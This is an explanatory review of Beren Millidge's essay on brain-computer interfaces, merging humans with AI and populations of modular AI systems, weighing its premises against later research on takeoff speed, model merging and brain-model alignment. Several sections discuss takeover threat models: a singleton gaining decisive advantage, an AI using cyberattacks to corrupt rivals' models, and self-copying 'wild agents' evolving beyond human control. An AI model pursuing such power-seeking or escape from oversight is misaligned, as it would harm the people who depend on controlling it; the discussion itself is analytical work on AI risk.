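# Beren Millidge on brain-computer interfaces, merging with AI and an ecosystem of modular minds

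## The essay and its argument in outline

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from a brain, writes signals into it, or both. Beren Millidge, a researcher in computational neuroscience and machine learning, discusses what BCIs might eventually be for in an essay posted on the discussion forum LessWrong as *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* (2023). He expects AI to arrive as a large and changing population of systems, with no single machine in charge, and argues that humans who want to keep a place in that world will have to join their brains to AI models through BCIs. The "modular minds" are AI systems, and later humans, built from interchangeable parts that can be added, swapped and shared.

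Millidge published the essay on his personal site, *Beren's Blog*, on 23 April 2023 and reposted it to LessWrong on 21 July. He warned at the top that it was much more speculative than his previous posts, though he thought it pointed to a side of the future that people were underrating. Despite this warning, he often writes with more certainty, calling the evidence for one of his premises "pretty definitive" and describing merging as inevitable if humanity is to survive. The essay reports no experiments and extrapolates from the state of machine learning in the spring of 2023, when GPT-4 was new.

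Millidge took a doctorate in machine learning and computational neuroscience at Edinburgh, then worked at Oxford on how brains learn. *A warm welcome to Beren*, from the MRC Brain Network Dynamics Unit, describes his overarching goal as merging the two fields. According to his curriculum vitae, he was head of research at Conjecture, a London company working on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want), from September 2022 to May 2023, so he wrote the essay while working there. After a few weeks as a cofounder of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, he left to start the AI company Zyphra in July 2023, where he is chief scientist. He has remained interested in BCIs and is a co-author, with Warner, Mago and colleagues, of *ZUNA* (2026), which presents Zyphra's model of brain signals recorded at the scalp as a step towards turning thoughts into text.

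### The concepts the argument relies on

Gresham College, a London institution that gives public lectures, traces research on brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) back at least to 1924, when the German psychiatrist Hans Berger first recorded human brain activity with electrodes. In the usual scheme, described in GreaterWrong's *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a sensor records brain activity, a program learns which signal patterns go with which intention, and a computer carries out the matching command. Electrodes on the scalp need no surgery. Implants touch the nervous tissue, and some can stimulate it as well as record its activity.

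Millidge uses "merging" to mean joining a human brain to AI models so closely that they exchange internal states directly, and not only through words and screens. This is a much closer connection than one that lets a person move a cursor by thought.

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more influence than others, and passes on a result. The network's weights are the numbers that set those influences, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs improve. A trained network turns each word or picture it receives into an embedding, a list of numbers (often thousands) that represents it internally. The space of all embeddings a network can form is its latent space, where things with similar meanings tend to lie close together.

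Directions in this space can have meanings too. A network can learn to compress photographs of celebrities' faces into embeddings and to redraw the faces from them. In a companion post, *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* (2023), Millidge recalls that the latent spaces of such networks have recognisable directions for "wearing sunglasses" and "long hair". If z is the embedding of a face without sunglasses and d is the sunglasses direction, redrawing from z + d gives roughly the same person in sunglasses. If h is the long-hair direction, redrawing from z + d + h gives the person both sunglasses and long hair, and using 2h instead of h makes the hair longer.

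When Millidge calls the insides of neural networks linear, he means that features can be added together and scaled. In a reply to readers of the companion post, he described an encoder f that turns an input x into an embedding, z = f(x), and a decoder g that turns the embedding into an output, y = g(z). Both f and g may be complicated and thoroughly nonlinear. His claim concerns only the embedding space, where adding and scaling embeddings should produce sensible sums and scalings of features once g has decoded them. Asked about counter-evidence, he guessed that networks are "90% linear" in how they represent features, but called the number completely uncalibrated.

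A base model is a large general-purpose AI model from which people make customised versions. The standard way of customising one is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, say legal contracts or drawings in one artist's style. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every weight in the model, which makes each custom version as bulky as the original. An adapter avoids this by leaving the base model's weights alone and adding a small set of new ones. The best-known kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, LoRA replaces it with

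W′ = W + BA,

where B is a tall, thin table and A a short, wide one. For a W of 4,096 rows by 4,096 columns, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a B with 8 columns and an A with 8 rows hold 65,536 between them, or one 256th as many. Because the change is a plain addition, a user can in principle apply two adapters to the same base at chosen strengths s and t:

W′ = W + s·B₁A₁ + t·B₂A₂.

Millidge thinks the result mostly behaves like a blend of the two, and he attributes this to the linearity of latent spaces. The formula itself does not guarantee it.

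The remaining terms concern the pace of AI development. Millidge says that for many years the main worry was a fast takeoff, in which one AI system undergoes recursive self-improvement, each round making the next one faster or stronger, until it dominates humanity. Such a system would be a singleton, a single agent powerful enough to control the whole world. In a slow takeoff, the transition takes years and involves many actors, and no single system leaps far ahead. "Slow" is relative, and some participants in the debate instead defined takeoff speed by economic growth. Millidge dismisses that measure in a footnote as exceptionally bad.

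### The premises

Millidge did not number his steps, and his essay moves back and forth between forecasting, neuroscience and strategy. His argument, put in order, is roughly as follows.

1. Takeoff is slow. Training ever larger models is becoming too expensive for growth in size to continue at its old pace, so AI will spread through many companies and through the economy over years, more like electrification than like nuclear weapons.
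2. AI becomes a population of customised systems. Hard, open-ended tasks need the common sense that only a large base model has, but specialised versions of that model do better at particular jobs, and adapters make the versions cheap to create and combine. Millidge had long expected many small separate models instead, and says he miscalculated.
3. Such populations evolve and outcompete unaided humans. AI agents can copy themselves almost instantly and can pass code and weights to one another, much as bacteria pass genes sideways. Humans use more energy and take far longer to reproduce.
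4. Brains and deep networks represent the world in similar, mostly linear ways. Deep learning, on this view, does not produce alien minds, because powerful general minds end up alike.
5. A BCI with enough bandwidth, meaning enough information read and written per second, could therefore join the two. Millidge thinks fairly simple encoders and decoders would do the translating, and that working technology seems feasible within a few decades.
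6. Humans must merge with AI to compete, and must also stop AI populations from evolving out of control. Millidge's condition for the latter is a monopoly on agency: only humans, and agents they closely control, pursue goals of their own. What he wants to prevent is a world of "wild agents", AI agents that copy themselves and evolve outside human control.

The conclusion rests on two arguments, either of which could fail without the other. The first, about competition, is meant to show that humans need to merge with AI, and the second, about engineering, is meant to show that they can. If brains and AI models turned out to be easy to connect but AI arrived as a singleton, BCIs might be valuable but would not determine who controls the future, since that would depend on the singleton's values. If the competition came as Millidge fears but brains could not be connected to AI models, humans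 would need to merge and be unable to.

The competitive part of the argument depends most on slow takeoff, because competition among many AI systems requires many of them to exist. It depends less on customisation through adapters than the title suggests. Evolution needs systems that copy themselves with variations, some of which spread better than others, and unrelated models could do this as well as variants of one base model. Adapters would speed the process up, though. Millidge notes that the modularity that might make AI systems easier to control also makes a population of them more evolvable.

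On the engineering side, the argument depends most on bandwidth, which Millidge calls the only fundamental bottleneck. If brains and models represent things similarly, translating between them would be easy. In the simplest case, z ≈ Mb, where b is the list of signals recorded from a brain, z is the model's embedding of the same thing, and M is a fixed table of numbers that engineers would fit from examples. If brains and models are less alike than he supposes, a more elaborate translator might still work, but no translator can recover information that the device never recorded.

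The essay mostly takes for granted the step that connects the two lines, which is that a merged human would keep up. Millidge writes that people must eventually lift the limits of their brains and bodies, and that merging is how to do it, but doesn't estimate how much of the gap merging would close.

He also does not think merging is enough. Even if every AI system stayed under human control, he expects people to want to augment themselves. Unaugmented humans would then face competition from their own posthuman descendants rather than from AI, which he thinks makes very little difference in the long run. This is why the sixth premise has a second half. He sees two ways to restrain evolution. One is to build a singleton with the right values, and the other is for augmented humans to act together to prevent large, freely evolving AI populations. He considers the singleton unlikely and says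 neither will happen by default.

### What merging is supposed to make possible

Millidge gives six abilities that he expects to follow once BCIs work well enough:

- communicating with AI models directly by thought, which would include adding new senses, feeding external sensors into one's experience, and translating languages internally
- "downloading" packages of skill and knowledge, in the manner of the film *The Matrix*
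- telepathic communication with AI systems and with other people
- exact transfer of memories, and of what an experience is like, between humans and AI systems
- connecting animals to AI systems and to humans, so that people could communicate with them too
- eventually, networked societies or hive minds that combine human brains and AI models.

Millidge's idea of downloading skills shows how closely his picture of merged humans follows his picture of modular AI. A fine-tuned model or an adapter already packages a skill so that a compatible base model can take it on at once, and Millidge imagines integrating such packages into a person's own latent space. He does not specify where in the person the skill would be stored. A commenter under *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* pointed out that physical neurons cannot form connections that fast, so the skill would have to be stored in an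 artificial part of the brain, and asked why one would not then replace the whole brain with the artificial material.

Millidge compares the change as a whole to the invention of language. Language lets minds communicate, but only through a narrow stream of discrete symbols, and people need years to learn to encode their thoughts in words and decode those of others. With a BCI, he argues, people could exchange the embeddings themselves, which he regards as the natural language of minds. He also expects a political effect. He considers poor communication and coordination a key weakness in humanity's defence against AI in a slow takeoff, and thinks BCIs could turn many people into "supercoordinators" and make the species more like a hive mind. He expects this to have a mixture of good and bad consequences.

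## Why the essay expects many customised AI systems instead of one

Millidge expected a slow takeoff partly because of the cost of training. In April 2023 he estimated that GPT-4 had cost at least 100 million dollars to train, and expected a successor to cost over a billion within a few years. He thought only the largest technology companies could afford a further tenfold increase, and beyond that only powerful states, which seemed years away from trying. Growth in model size would therefore have to stop for a while. Rivals would catch up, and running or even training a frontier model would become a commodity service. He also saw little evidence so far of recursive self-improvement, the process most likely to put one developer far ahead of the others. In a footnote to *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, however, he allowed a "reasonable chance" that further scaling would set it off.

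### How the forecast has fared

Even if scaling paused, capabilities did not slow down. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability score, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task the models can complete, and growth in that measure sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both dates roughly match the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

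The timing supports part of Millidge's forecast, since he had expected something other than size to become the main source of improvement. He returned to this in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), after Anthropic previewed a model that it was withholding from general release because of its hacking ability. He had no inside information, but he guessed that Mythos had 10 to 20 trillion weights, which would make it the first publicly previewed model of that size. He thought the extra size brought broad but modest gains at exponentially rising cost, while the leap in hacking came from reinforcement learning on cyberattacks, where a program can easily check whether an attempt succeeded. If he is right, companies kept paying for larger models and also found a second way to improve them, so the pause he had thought unavoidable never had to happen.

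His forecast about competition has held up better. The industry analysts at SemiAnalysis divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. Their *Are open models catching up* describes how the gap between closed models and open ones, whose weights anyone can download, widens when one laboratory jumps ahead at the start of an era and narrows as others work out what it did. Millidge expected the same to happen with Mythos. He thought existing open models could probably match its hacking skills within a year, because they were held back more by a lack of suitable practice environments and example data than by their size.

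Customers do not always want the best model either. In August 2026, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison quoted figures from a Financial Times story about Anthropic's best model struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived. But Willison (2026) also lists annualised revenue of 65 billion dollars for Anthropic in July, up from 47 billion in May, and over 40 billion for OpenAI. This looks more like a market with a few very large sellers and imitators close behind than a commodity trade.

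Millidge's remark about self-improvement has held up least well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The team examined computing power, staffing, employee surveys and performance data for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

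The AP (2026) headline, that development was running around twice as fast as a year before, is a central estimate with large uncertainty in both directions. The speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Most of the tasks have clear answers, which real research often lacks. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

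Even so, it led forecasters to change their predictions substantially. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's numbers to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (Counting 80% of a doubling multiplicatively gives 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 below 4%. They now expect that, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI will probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors.

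Anthropic's own figures support the same conclusion. The company has shared a graph showing how the percentage of its research and development tasks at various levels of automation has changed over time. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if the trend continues, AI researchers of that standard will arrive in late 2027. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model must rerun a published paper's code and reproduce its results. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later.

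There had been little evidence of AI improving AI, but that had changed by late 2026. This does not make a singleton likely, because a whole field can speed up without any one member pulling far ahead of the others.

### What a singleton would need

Millidge took up this distinction in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, the first post in a planned series. He published it on Beren's Blog on 7 January 2026, ten months before METR's assessment, and described the series as a follow-up to earlier posts, including the 2023 essay. He calls a future in which one AI controls everything "monotheism". In "polytheism", many AIs of roughly comparable power coexist, at least for a long time. They might form an oligopoly of a few systems or a "fully diluted" world of almost countless ones.

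He asks what an AI would need in order to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome all rivals. It needs a head start, and it needs self-improvement to magnify that head start before anyone catches up. How far it does so depends on the returns to capability. A simple model, not Millidge's own, makes the dependence visible. Let capability C grow as

dC/dt = kCᵖ,

and let two laboratories follow the same curve, the leader a time D ahead. If p = 1, growth is exponential and the leader stays ahead by the constant factor e^(kD). If p is below 1, the ratio between them shrinks towards 1, so the follower catches up in relative terms. Only if p is above 1 does the ratio grow without limit.

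The length of one round of improvement matters as much. If capability grows exponentially with a doubling time T, a lead of time D gives the leader an advantage of 2^(D/T). A six-month lead is therefore worth a factor of 2 if the doubling time is six months, but 2^26, or about 67 million, if it is one week. Earlier proponents of fast takeoff, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, assumed rounds lasting seconds to hours because they expected an AI to think at the clock speed of a processor. Millidge replies that current models produce at most a few thousand tokens (pieces of words) per second, and that training a successor takes three to six months. In a close race, this leaves time for very few rounds.

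A reader of the 2023 essay argued the opposite in the comments. Human brains are slow, the reader said, and an AI able to do research on its own might think 20 to 100 times faster and spend its first year finding ways to speed itself up further. Takeoff would stay slow only while AI needed people for open-ended research. After that, the window might be one to four years, even if AI never surpassed human intelligence in any way except speed. Another reader objected that the AI should be compared with humanity's combined research effort, not one person's. The long training times Millidge cites in 2026 partly answer the first reader's argument, because a faster AI would still have to wait for its successor to train. This does not apply to improvements in the software around the model, or to a model that learns as it works, and Millidge concedes that both could go faster.

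Millidge thinks the circumstantial evidence points to returns below p = 1. Each constant improvement in a model's prediction error requires twice the resources, and algorithms have improved steadily while the field producing them was probably growing exponentially. He gives Moore's law as a counterexample because, as far as he knows, chips improved exponentially for decades without exponential growth in the industry's investment and headcount. Chips, power and buildings also take months or years to obtain, no matter how intelligent the AI ordering them is.

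METR's findings somewhat weaken this part of the argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the assessment as finding no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. A few months of data from one company cannot determine the exponent, but they make the sublinear guess less plausible than it was in January. The estimate for Anthropic's models alone is also higher than the one that includes other laboratories, and if that difference persisted, it would help a leader extend its lead.

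A capable leader must still turn intelligence into control within the same window. Millidge considers cyberattack the quickest means, because an AI inside a rival's computers could delete or quietly corrupt the rival's models. He thinks defence generally has the advantage in computer security, but suspects a fully self-improved superintelligence would be very good at attack. Elections and market dominance take too long to decide a race measured in months.

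The remaining obstacle is that weaker rivals can combine against the leader. Millidge draws this point from strategy games such as *Civilization*. A bigger empire grows faster, so its lead compounds until it beats the computer players, but human opponents anticipate this and gang up on the leader. If one AI has 30% of all power and five others have 14% each, it can beat any one of them but loses to an alliance of three, which together hold 42%. He expects such coalitions to keep an oligopoly fairly stable unless growth is extremely fast.

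Millidge leans only "weakly away" from a very strong runaway loop and calls confident predictions foolhardy. He was more confident in 2023, when he called the evidence for slow takeoff "pretty definitive". He also points out that many safeguards against a misaligned AI would equally prevent an aligned one from removing misaligned competitors. These safeguards therefore push towards a world of many AIs, which he notes may be more dangerous.

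The ecosystem in the 2023 essay requires more than a stable oligopoly, though, because five or six giant AIs restraining one another would be too few to behave like a population. Millidge relies on customisation to explain how a few strong developers would give rise to a great variety of systems.

### Why customised large models and not small ones

Millidge used to expect many small models, but he changed his mind because most useful language and image tasks are open-ended. A model that drafts legal letters, for instance, must handle whatever the client mentions, which takes the common sense of a large base model. Fine-tuning then specialises that model for a small fraction of the cost of training the base model.

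Millidge still expected small models to be used for tasks that need no general knowledge. He thought they would become something like ordinary software libraries, perhaps with a large model as a fallback when the small one fails. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, he later reports from experience that reinforcement learning can bring even small models to levels that previously required leading models with a trillion weights or more, and that model size seldom seems to be the main limit. The expectation he abandoned in 2023 may therefore have been less wrong than he thought for tasks with checkable answers.

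His main example of the ecosystem was CivitAI, a website where people share customised versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with downloadable weights. One user might upload an adapter for a watercolour style and another an adapter for a particular character. A third can download both, set how strongly each applies, and generate the character in watercolour. Millidge admitted that, beyond uses like this, the ability to combine adapters was "largely academic" in 2023.

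### What happens when adapters are added

Adapters stay small even when they are made wider. An adapter of rank 16, with 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A, has 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the 16.8 million weights in a 4,096 by 4,096 table. Two adapters at strengths s and t turn the table W into W′ = W + s·B₁A₁ + t·B₂A₂. For one table and one input x, W′x is exactly the original output plus s times the first adapter's contribution plus t times the second's. If the tasks use different kinds of input, so that B₂A₂x is close to zero whenever x belongs to the first task, the adapters barely interfere with each other.

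But a network has more than one table, with nonlinear units between them. A common kind, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If a ReLU's input is −3 and two adapters each add 2 to it, either adapter alone raises the input to −1 and the output stays at 0. Both together raise the input to 1, so the output becomes 1. Testing each adapter separately would show no effect on the output, so those tests could not predict the result of combining them.

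Depth causes trouble even without such units. Suppose two tables act in succession, W₁ and then W₂, and adapters P and Q each change both. The combined network computes

(W₂ + P₂ + Q₂)(W₁ + P₁ + Q₁),

and multiplying this out produces the terms P₂Q₁ and Q₂P₁. In these, one adapter acts on changes the other has made. Neither adapter met them in training. When the adapters are small the cross terms are smaller still, which helps to explain why mixing often works.

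Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtracted a base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version and called the difference a task vector. Adding the task vectors of two image classifiers to their shared base model produced a single model that kept on average about 99% of the separate specialists' accuracy, and adding eight kept about 91%. Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, merged up to eight specialist language models at sizes from 1 to 64 billion weights. Larger models merged more easily, and a merger of eight large specialists often did better on unfamiliar tasks than a model trained on all eight specialists' tasks at once.

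Later tests on language models are less encouraging. *A Systematic Study of Model Merging Techniques in Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested six merging methods on four open models, with twelve fine-tuned versions of each, and scored the results on sixteen benchmarks. Only simple addition of task vectors reliably brought gains. More elaborate methods, several of them designed to reduce interference, typically made the models significantly worse. *Pause Recycling LoRAs and Prioritize Mechanisms to Uncover Limits and Effectiveness* (Chen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adapters trained on separate facts could be combined to answer questions that need both. For example, if one adapter is trained on who Anna's husband is and another on where he lives, the combination should be able to answer where Anna's husband lives. Combined adapters often failed at such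 questions, especially when the base model had been trained on little related material.

These results are reasonably consistent with each other. Mixing a style with a subject requires only that two changes coexist, and on CivitAI a person adjusts their strengths until the picture looks right. Reasoning from one module's knowledge to another's requires the modules to work together in a way neither has learned. Millidge's "cognitive modules" would need to do a good deal of this kind of reasoning.

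### Are features really directions?

Millidge credits the success of adapter mixing to the linearity of latent spaces. He calls his explanation for this linearity highly uncertain. Large datasets contain many examples that differ slightly along the same dimensions, such as faces with hair of every length. A network could memorise each region of examples separately, or arrange them on a complicated curved surface that its later layers would have to decode. Representing each dimension as a direction takes fewer resources, and because the network can scale and add directions, it can handle combinations it has never seen.

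The argument fits features that vary in amount better than it fits others. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. This makes sense, because a straight line would put Sunday far from Monday. When they changed the position on the circle inside two of the models, the answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday changed accordingly, so the models were using the circle to calculate. Moving forward a day requires rotating the embedding, which can't be done by adding the same vector to every day. But rotation is still mathematically linear, and the circle lies in a flat plane within the latent space, so the finding limits Millidge's claim more than it refutes it. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found a clearer exception in small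 recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, some of which stored an item's position in the size of a vector rather than its direction.

Even perfectly linear features would not guarantee that adapters' effects add up. Millidge uses linearity to describe embeddings, whereas an adapter changes the weights that produce them. The ReLU example shows that the combined effect of weight changes can differ from the sum of their separate effects before the model produces an embedding. Successfully steering a model along a "long hair" direction is therefore only indirect evidence that two skills will combine.

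### What today's agents consist of

Most specialisation of AI agents now happens in text. A developer takes a general model, writes instructions for it, and connects it to tools such as a web browser or a company database. Anthropic's Agent Skills, introduced in October 2025, are folders of written instructions, scripts and other files that the model loads when a task needs them. These are modules in much the sense Millidge had in mind, since people can share, swap and combine them, but they don't change the model's weights. Millidge had noticed this possibility in 2023, when he described programs that call a language model as one step in a larger loop. A commenter on *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* thought he underrated it, and suggested that much of intelligence lies in culture, in the theories and textbooks that one can put in a model's context.

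Practical reasons help explain why text has done so well. Developers of the leading closed models do not release the weights, so outsiders can attach their own adapters only through whatever service the developer offers. Written instructions also carry over, more or less, from one model to the next, while an adapter fits only the base model it was trained on. Apple does use adapters on its phones, where one small model loads different ones for tasks such as summarising. It also lets outside developers train their own, but they have to retrain them for each new version of the model.

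AI development has meanwhile moved partly away from using separate weights for each specialty. If Millidge's account of Mythos is right, Anthropic added cyberattack practice to the general training of its flagship instead of creating a separate hacking model, so every copy has the skill.

Many AI systems already exist, but a large share of them are the same few models with different instructions. That is enough for many agents to compete, and it doesn't undermine the takeoff premise. It does weaken the analogy behind Millidge's hope of downloading skills into a person, because a suitable network can take on a skill from an adapter without studying it, whereas instructions are text that people can already read at normal speed.

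## Connecting brains to AI models: shared representations and bandwidth

A person's brain would need a direct connection to a model to take on a skill the way a network takes on an adapter. Millidge is confident that engineers can build this connection because of three claims, about how similar the representations in brains and models are, how simple it is to translate between them, and bandwidth. He presents these claims together, but any of them could be true while the others were false.

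A reader of *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* asked whether Millidge meant linearity in the brain literally or as an analogy, and suggested citing some literature if he meant it literally. The reader also noted that biological neurons work very differently from artificial ones. That difference matters less than it seems, because Millidge's claim is about patterns of activity across many neurons, which could add and scale linearly even if no single neuron did. The request for literature is fair, and neuroscientists have produced a good deal of it.

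### Predicting brain activity from a language model

In the standard experiment, a volunteer listens to stories while a scanner or a set of electrodes records brain activity. Researchers give a transcript of the same stories to a language model and save its embedding of each word. They then fit

y = Mx + b,

where x is the embedding, y is the activity at each recorded site, M is a table of numbers and b is a baseline. Finally they predict the activity for a story they left out of the fitting and correlate the prediction with the recording. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) covers 25 recent studies, of which 22 use this method.

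*Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) describes a typical case. Seven people heard autobiographical stories from a radio programme in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow. The researchers fitted the map on nine stories and tested it on another. Because blood flow lags behind neural activity, they predicted each scan from words heard roughly two to eight seconds earlier.

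In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the best language models predicted nearly all the predictable variation in one set of brain recordings. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, found that some studies in this literature assigned moments to the training and test sets at random. Because brain signals change slowly, most test moments then fall right beside a nearly identical training moment, and the map can score well without capturing anything about language. Hadidi and colleagues also found that simple facts, such as a word's position and how fast the words were coming, predicted the recordings about as well as trained language models did. They accept that many studies avoid these mistakes.

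In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) found that they could predict people's brain activity from only 1–3% of the dimensions of an LLM's embeddings. They used recordings from nine people with a total of 1,330 electrodes inside their skulls who listened to a podcast, three people with implanted electrodes who watched the film *Cars 2*, and eight people who heard stories in an fMRI scanner. They tested their predictions on unbroken stretches of speech or whole stories that they had held out. In the podcast recordings, they needed an average of 20 dimensions. The useful directions were also much the same from person to person. When Paris and Finn found them using everyone except one participant, they could usually predict that participant's activity with about as few dimensions, although they still had to fit a new map from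 those directions to the new brain.

This is the best support in recent work for a literal reading of Millidge's claim, since a linear map connects part of an embedding to part of a brain's activity, and different people share that part, though it is small. The directions along which the embeddings vary most were not the ones that best predicted brain activity, which Paris and Finn take as a sign that the two systems organise information differently. They can't tell whether the overlap looks small because current recordings are crude or because the embeddings lack much of what the brain represents.

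They also give an example of how a correlation can mislead. The embedding directions that predicted brain activity carried information about how loud the speech was, although the language model had seen only a transcript. Presumably some words tend to come in louder passages, so the embeddings helped predict the brain's response to sound without representing sound.

Jia (2026) set a much harder test in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* Among other requirements, a model's embeddings had to beat controls, such as random numbers with similar statistics and the same embeddings shifted in time, and reproduce the pattern of relationships between brain areas. None of 146 comparisons passed, though 196 of 414 results met the looser standard of beating a simple baseline. The failure is informative, but it doesn't show that models and brains are unalike. In the podcast recordings, one person's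 brain activity also failed the test of relationships between brain areas when compared with another's, so that test may have been too strict for anything to pass with those data.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) takes a different approach and damages the similarity to see what happens. It trained language models to predict brain activity badly while maintaining their ordinary performance on the same text. The models became worse at other language tasks, particularly those involving meaning and grammar. The paper concludes that alignment with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. The results also fit a more modest explanation. Brain responses to a story depend on its meaning and grammar, so training a model to discard whatever predicts those responses could simply remove information about both.

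Even a good fit may not identify the right model. In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) generated artificial responses from each of twenty vision models and tested whether the usual linear fitting could identify which model had produced them. The best-fitting model was not always the true source. A linear map is flexible enough to make somewhat different systems look alike.

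### Do AI models converge with one another?

If powerful minds end up alike, as Millidge believes, separately trained AI models should too. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that they do. They proposed that better models converge on a shared representation of the reality behind their training data, whether that data is text or images. To test this, they used captioned images to check whether the items that a vision model placed close together were also close together in a language model. The overlap was greater for more capable language models. But it reached only about 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that is strong agreement plus noise or weak agreement.

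Jha, Zhang and colleagues went further in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) by learning to translate text embeddings from one model's space into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both. In the best cases, the translated embedding and the true one had a cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Such translation would be impossible if each model arranged meanings in its own arbitrary way.

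The result supports Millidge's claim about similarity more than his claim about simple translation, because the translator was a neural network rather than a single table M. The translator also depended on large collections of clean embeddings, which a computer can produce in minutes, whereas a brain yields a few hours of noisy recordings from a tiny sample of its neurons.

### From reading a brain to writing into one

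Millidge's connection would have to carry information both ways, while the experiments on language models and brains only predict brain activity when someone hears a story. Researchers can use such predictions to reconstruct language from brain activity, as Tang and colleagues did in *Semantic Reconstruction of Continuous Language from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2023) after recording three people for 16 hours each in an fMRI scanner. Their program proposed word sequences, predicted the brain activity each would cause, and kept those whose predictions best matched the scan. It often recovered the gist of a story but not the exact words.

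Running the map backwards to recover the whole embedding is another matter. Two of the models that Paris and Finn used have embeddings of 4,096 numbers, and 1–3% of that is roughly 40 to 120 dimensions. Suppose u is a change to the embedding in one of the other directions, so that Mu = 0. Then

M(x + u) + b = Mx + b,

and the predicted brain activity is identical with or without the change. Someone who knew only y could not tell the two embeddings apart. Better recordings might reveal more of these directions, but that is a hope about future devices, and the present correlations do not establish it.

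Writing a thought into a brain also requires knowing which neurons to stimulate and how the rest of the brain will respond. Knowing which activity normally accompanies a word isn't enough to determine either. Creating a lasting memory is harder still, because brains are thought to store memories largely in the strengths of the connections between neurons, and stimulating a pattern of activity for a second does not set those strengths to chosen values.

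Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, raises a further objection for physical skills, using the example of a pianist. A pattern of activity copied from one pianist's cortex would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles, sense of touch and habits for correcting mistakes. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up learning, but the body would still have to take part. Jiang leaves open whether a BCI could write in facts and abstract concepts, which are closer to what Millidge means by downloading knowledge.

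### How much bandwidth would it take?

An embedding of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, contains 65,536 bits. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second. Sending one embedding at that rate would take about 1.8 hours.

Their estimate counts only differences that matter to the task. An expert typist produces about 10 characters per second, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of new information, so the rate is about 10 bits per second. Movement does not seem to limit this rate. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first memorise one of about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder did so in 5.5 seconds, which is about 12 bits per second with hardly any use of the hands. Some activities they list are faster, such as reading at 28–45 bits per second,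 but none comes near the roughly one billion bits per second that the senses take in.

The 1.8 hours is a worst case, because compression would greatly shorten the message. If only 20 dimensions matter, as in the podcast recordings, sending them takes 320 bits, or 32 seconds. If the embedding represents a 20-word English sentence, the sender can send the sentence instead. That takes around 100 bits, or 10 seconds, and a recipient with the same model can compute the embedding from it. Exchanging embeddings directly would therefore help most with thoughts that people can't easily put into words.

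Neural signals may also carry far more information than behaviour reveals. By Zheng and Meister's figures, a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as a whole person's behaviour. A thousand neurons signalling independently would carry 10,000 bits per second and could deliver the uncompressed embedding in under seven seconds. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Paradromics, which makes implants and so has a commercial interest in the question, estimates that coordinating the joints requires 465 bits per second.

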